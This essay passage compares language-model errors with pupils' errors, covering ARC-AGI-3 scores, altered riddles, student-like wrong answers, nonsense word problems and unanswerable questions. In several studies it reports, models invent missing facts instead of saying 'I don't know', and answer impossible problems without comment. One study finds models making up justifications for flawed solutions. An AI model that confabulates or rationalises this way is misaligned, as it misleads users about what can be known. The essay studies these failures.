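A third behaviour that answered questions with both labels would earn the same reward as Alice during this training. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when several behaviours tie for the highest reward, one that starts with a higher probability moves further ahead of the others. If the model initially favoured Alice over this more useful behaviour, training on label A would therefore increase Alice's lead.

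The effect also appeared with 20 behaviours, each of which answered questions with three of six labels. After training on labels A, D and F, the model got about 60% of the questions with those labels right and none of the others. In a third experiment, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. None of the behaviours in the original mixture answered questions from 2027.

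One variation replaced refusals with a systematic error, which is closer to a pupil's bug. With the wrong label, the model gave the letter after the correct one, such as C instead of B. Training on one label again made the results with the other label worse.

These experiments are highly artificial. The researchers trained the model to behave differently depending on a label unrelated to the question, and in most experiments the model stated the name of the behaviour it was using. One experiment replaced the labels with two kinds of question, and another used a 27-billion-parameter model. But the researchers found it difficult to make several of these changes at once, and they say that natural failures may look different. The experiments show that training can improve performance by selecting among existing behaviours, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

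### Games with unfamiliar rules

Tests designed to be unfamiliar can show whether newer models do better on problems for which they have not learned the right procedure. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

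| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | – | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 97.7% |

ARC Prize published the May figure in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores on its *Results* page, which does not label the setup. The November scores are presumably for the adapted setup, because the page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its adapted score and not its standard one.

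These scores compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so they are not percentages of games solved. A solution that takes many actions earns less than one that takes few. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. OpenAI found that this setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest moves. The adapted setup also preserves the reasoning and condenses long histories, which raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some of its earlier failures therefore came from lost information, even if they looked like an inability to work out the rules.

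For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. At the highest setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

Researchers cannot tell from the scores which kinds of error became rarer, so they have to examine the games themselves. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and called one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly saw what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. This resembles learning a narrow rule from a few examples, except that the model forms the rule during the game.

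The near-perfect scores in the adapted setup are strong evidence that the best models can now correct such rules, combine several discoveries and carry out a plan with few mistakes, at least in games of this kind. They are weaker evidence about selection errors, because a game player who uses an unsuitable method can see that the next screen is not what they expected. A model answering a textbook problem usually gets no such warning.

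GPT-6 Astra made good use of this feedback when ARC Prize gave it a tool for running code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat and for guards that move. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Running code can help a model detect a wrong rule if the model has observations to test the rule against. A program could similarly check the formula in the two-ball problem by simulating the balls' paths, but the model would have to start the check itself.

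ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real tasks, and does not regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence. The games are also more familiar than they were in March, because developers have had months to study the public ones. The main scores come from different games, but these have the same format.

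## Whether models err as students do

Pupils and models both use familiar rules on problems where those rules fail, but their errors may still differ. To find out, researchers have to give people and models the same problems and compare the wrong answers. The most direct comparison uses riddles, with adults rather than pupils as the human participants.

### Riddles with the trick removed

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it no longer needed a trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day.

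Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every riddle ten times without extended reasoning. A hundred adults answered six riddles each, with no time limit.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct answers | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct answers | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: answers that relied on a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: answers that relied on a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

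In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, models had looked for a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, taking the riddle literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to the originals. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved more than 95% of the originals, but Claude solved 35% of the altered riddles and Gemini solved 86%.

To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. The latter change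 would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to 43%. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini recalled as many riddles as Claude and still solved most of the altered ones.

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but found that others also worked. For example, the cowboy could have arrived at midnight and left on Sunday morning. The table counts such answers as correct. Under the stricter rule, people scored 36.7% on the originals and 77.4% on the altered riddles, and the models still did better on the originals. The two kinds of riddle also overlap somewhat, since the researchers' key gives a literal answer for four of the 30 originals, such as "a kitten" for the riddle that asks what looks and acts like a cat but isn't one.

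A bigger problem is that the people and the models started with different knowledge. The researchers discarded people's answers to riddles they already knew, but kept models' answers to riddles the models could recite. Someone who knows the riddle about the horse might also answer the altered version with the horse's name, just as practice with one method misled people in the water-jar experiments. A fairer test would teach people the original riddles first and let the models reason before answering, as the people could.

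The resemblance between models' errors and people's can also change quickly. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested people and models on 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people say the camera costs 40 cents, but it costs 20. People gave the tempting answer to 55% of the puzzles and a late version of GPT-3 gave it to 80%, while the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4 never did. Even when the researchers told it to answer without any working, it gave the tempting answer only 10% of the time.

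### The wrong options that students choose

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with real students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, biology and other subjects. When a model chose a wrong option, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest were only slightly closer to the students than the smallest.

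The match was weaker when the researchers scored the text of each option separately, so that a model never saw the options side by side. The models then favoured the students' most common error 39% to 44% of the time. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the probabilities they gave to the wrong options and the shares of students who chose them was between 0.28 and 0.37 when options were scored by letter, and between 0.13 and 0.18 when they were scored by text.

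A rate of 59% may be as high as another student's. If the wrong options attract 30%, 20% and 15% of students, a randomly chosen student who gets the question wrong has a 46% chance of picking the most common error. But test writers often base wrong options on common mistakes, and a model might choose one only because it looks most like a right answer. A wrong multiple-choice answer is also much weaker evidence of a procedure than the digits a pupil writes in a subtraction problem.

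### Predicting a pupil's next mistake

A model might be able to predict pupils' errors without making them itself. *MalruleLib* tests this with 101 faulty rules from education research. The model sees one wrong answer and must predict the same pupil's answer to another problem. For example, a pupil evaluates $\sqrt{x^2+25}$ at $x=8$ and gets 13 by taking the root of each term separately and adding the results. This pupil would give the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north as 11 instead of about 8.5.

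Nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters solved 65.7% of the problems correctly. They predicted the pupil's wrong answer 56.1% of the time when the second problem had the same form as the first, and 40.5% of the time when it had a new form. Seeing the pupil's working raised the figure for new forms to 46.5%. Models given a description of the faulty rule instead of an example scored 32.3%. The paper suggests that descriptions leave it unclear where to apply the rule, and that training encourages models to correct mistakes rather than copy them.

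No model could score 100% on this test if some wrong answers fit several rules, as 45 does for 52 − 17. The test also uses simulated pupils that never make slips or switch between bugs, so real pupils would be harder to predict.

One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, predicted 77% of the wrong answers on problems of the same form but solved only 65% of the problems itself. Its success at imitating a bug is therefore weak evidence about whether its own errors come from that bug.

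### Problems that make no sense

In a 1980 French study, researchers told first- and second-graders that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain is. 78% calculated an age, for instance by adding the numbers to get 36. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review by Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, pupils may know that such an answer is nonsense. They have learned that a school problem has a numerical answer, which they can get by calculating with the numbers given.

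Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and ran each problem five times. The reasoning model o3 solved every standard problem every time. But when a problem lacked necessary information or described an impossible situation, the models declined to answer only about a third of the time. On 29% of these problems, o3 calculated an answer from the given numbers without comment.

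The models mostly declined to answer the captain problem and others like it, where the numbers obviously have nothing to do with the question, but they often missed subtler nonsense. The captain problem is famous for showing this habit in pupils, which is perhaps why the models did best on it.

Other problems make sense but require some knowledge of the world. In one, a man ties together pieces of rope 1.5 metres long to reach between poles 12 metres apart. Dividing gives eight pieces, but the knots use up some of the rope. Only one of the models' 25 answers, from GPT-5, was right. But on problems of this general kind, o3 took the real situation into account 85% of the time.

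That 85% is hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion that language models don't make sense of word problems. The review argues in part that a model does not calculate 3 + 2 and has merely learned which word usually follows "three plus two is". Studies of models' internal workings contradict this, at least for short sums. The review tested no pupils, and it predicts that models would still outperform them on the difficult problems.

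A better explanation for the similarity may be that models and students both learn mainly from problems that have an answer. Strohmaier and colleagues examined 213 studies of language models and word problems, and 146 of them used the GSM8K benchmark, where nearly all problems can be solved by calculating with the given numbers. A learner who practises only on such problems has no reason to ask whether a question makes sense.

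### How far the mechanisms match

In VanLehn's account, pupils generalise from examples that fit more than one rule. Models acquire shortcuts in the same way, but they may settle on different rules. Pupils learn subtraction in a fixed order, and taking the smaller digit from the larger is always right until the lesson on borrowing. A language model usually trains on many kinds of problem mixed together, so it may never go through a stage when that rule always works. Small transformers also learned the leading digits of a sum first, while pupils start with the units. I would therefore expect a model to develop different bugs from a pupil even if both learned from the same textbook.

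Models resemble students more closely when they are tested beyond their training. A model given an out-of-distribution problem is in much the same position as a pupil tested before the lesson. However, a teacher knows which lessons the class has had and can teach the missing one, while it is much harder to find out what a large language model's training text left out.

VanLehn also argued that pupils learn steps without knowing what they are for. Someone who doesn't know a step's purpose should have trouble noticing when it is missing. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested something similar with 195 people and nine reasoning models. They took solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the right answer, for instance by shuffling the steps or removing one. People solved 81% of the problems and recognised 75% of the spoiled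 solutions as flawed. All the models solved at least 94% of the problems, but GPT-5 recognised only 52% of the flawed solutions. Claude Fable 5 recognised the most, at 83%. The models' test included harder problems than the people's, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the difference.

When a step was missing, people did little better than chance, so this weakness is not unique to models. In four open models, the correct final answer contributed to the weakness. When a model had accepted a flawed solution, replacing its activations for the final answer with those for a wrong answer reversed the verdict in more than half of cases. A grader swayed by a correct answer may still understand what each step is for, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about that understanding.

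### Do models reach an impasse?

Repair theory applies only to a learner who gets stuck. A transformer can always calculate a next token, so it never has to stop like a pupil who cannot take one from zero. If models do get stuck, the evidence must come from their written working or their activations.

The closest experiments use questions that lack necessary information. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models unanswerable mathematics questions, such as a calculation with an undefined operation. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if they could not solve the problem. They did so for 17% to 54% of the questions. In other cases they invented the missing information, such as a handling charge of $9.99, or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit. Inventing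 a charge is rather like a pupil's repair, because both are small changes that get past the immediate difficulty.

The researchers also interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been going in circles, it could then reply that it didn't know. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a question was answerable. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers were more than 80% accurate.

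These results show that models often have information about the gap and fail to use it, but not that the models detected the gap before writing about it. A classifier that reads the activations late in the reasoning may be picking up doubts the model has already written down. The researchers also asked the models to explain why a question was unanswerable, but that request revealed that the question was unanswerable.

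In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often a model noted that information was missing and how often it declined to answer. After reinforcement learning on incomplete questions, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters noted the missing information in 78% of cases but declined to answer in only 64%. When the researchers trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, models that noted missing information almost always declined.

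Extended reasoning may even make it easier for a model to continue despite a gap in a problem or solution. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gives examples in which models without extended reasoning quickly pointed out the missing information, while reasoning models wrote at great length and then answered anyway. Sun, Yeo and colleagues examined how models graded flawed solutions and found cases where a model noted something odd and then made up a justification for it.

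In most of these experiments the question is missing something that no procedure could supply, whereas VanLehn's pupils lack a rule for a question that can be answered. To look for that kind of impasse, an experimenter could train a small model on every part of subtraction except borrowing from zero, then ask for 305 − 109 and similar problems many times. Repair theory predicts that the model would switch between a few recurring kinds of error from one attempt to the next, such as those that give 206, 106 and 204 here. If the model instead has many heuristics that give the right answer too little support, its errors should depend more on the particular numbers. The case for an impasse would be stronger if some internal signal appeared only on problems that need the missing rule, and if changing that signal changed which error the model made.

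### Similar answers with different causes

Some models rank 9.11 above 9.9, an error that looks like pupils' whole-number bias. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the models' error to how text is split into tokens. Software often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and the model then compares the 11 with the 9 at the end of 9.9.

Tokens may not be the full explanation either. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates a similar error in Llama 3.1 8B and suggests that it may depend on the prompt's format. One of its tests compares the same question with and without "Q:" in front. If the numbers are split into the same tokens in both prompts, the split alone cannot explain an error that occurs in only one. A pupil with a firm but mistaken belief about decimals would presumably get the question wrong in both formats.

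Students and models may also misalign the numbers in a sum for different reasons. A student might carelessly write a number one column over, while the misalignments in *AI-rithmetic* may come partly from tokens that hold several digits.

### What is worth borrowing from research on pupils

*Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) argues for applying theories of student error to models. In what Ben-Zeev calls rational errors, students extend a good strategy too far, and the paper argues that models do the same when a question has an unfamiliar sentence structure. This account describes many of the failures on trap problems and altered riddles well. It also lets researchers look specifically for one rule that produces both the right answers and the wrong ones.

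The strict test for a pupil's bug also works on a model, because it uses only answers. Looser methods are more likely to mislead. Zhang (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, classified the mistakes in four models' written solutions and found more procedural slips than conceptual misunderstandings. But a single solution does not show whether an error would recur, so the errors of a model with the two-column carry rule, for example, would look like occasional slips.

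The main argument against using these theories is that they explain pupils' errors by things that models may not have, such as a fixed order of lessons and ways of getting unstuck that pupils learned outside arithmetic. The catalogue of pupils' bugs is also a poor guide to what a model will get wrong. A test designed around it could miss a rule that no pupil would learn, and in the riddle study, people and models erred in opposite directions.

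I think researchers should use the methods for diagnosing students' errors, but test separately whether each explanation of those errors applies to models. One test is whether the same remedy works. According to repair theory, students who answer 305 − 109 with 206, 106 or 204 don't know how to borrow from zero, so teaching that step should eliminate all three errors. If a model gave the same three answers and training on that step removed only one of them, the other two would need a different explanation.
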